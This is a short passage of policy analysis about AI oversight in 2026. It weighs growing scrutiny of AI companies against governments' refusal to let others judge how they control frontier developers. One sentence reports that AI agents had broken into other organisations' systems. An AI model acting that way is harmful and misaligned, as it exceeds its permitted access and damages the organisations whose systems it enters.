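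Scrutiny of companies deepened during 2026, from questionnaires to outside investigations and promises of on-site evaluators, but this came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The hopeful reading is therefore fairly convincing for companies, provided the evaluators arrive and can publish. It has much less support for states. Governments have created several ways to discuss AI since 2023, but no government with frontier developers has agreed in any of them to let others judge how well it controls those developers.
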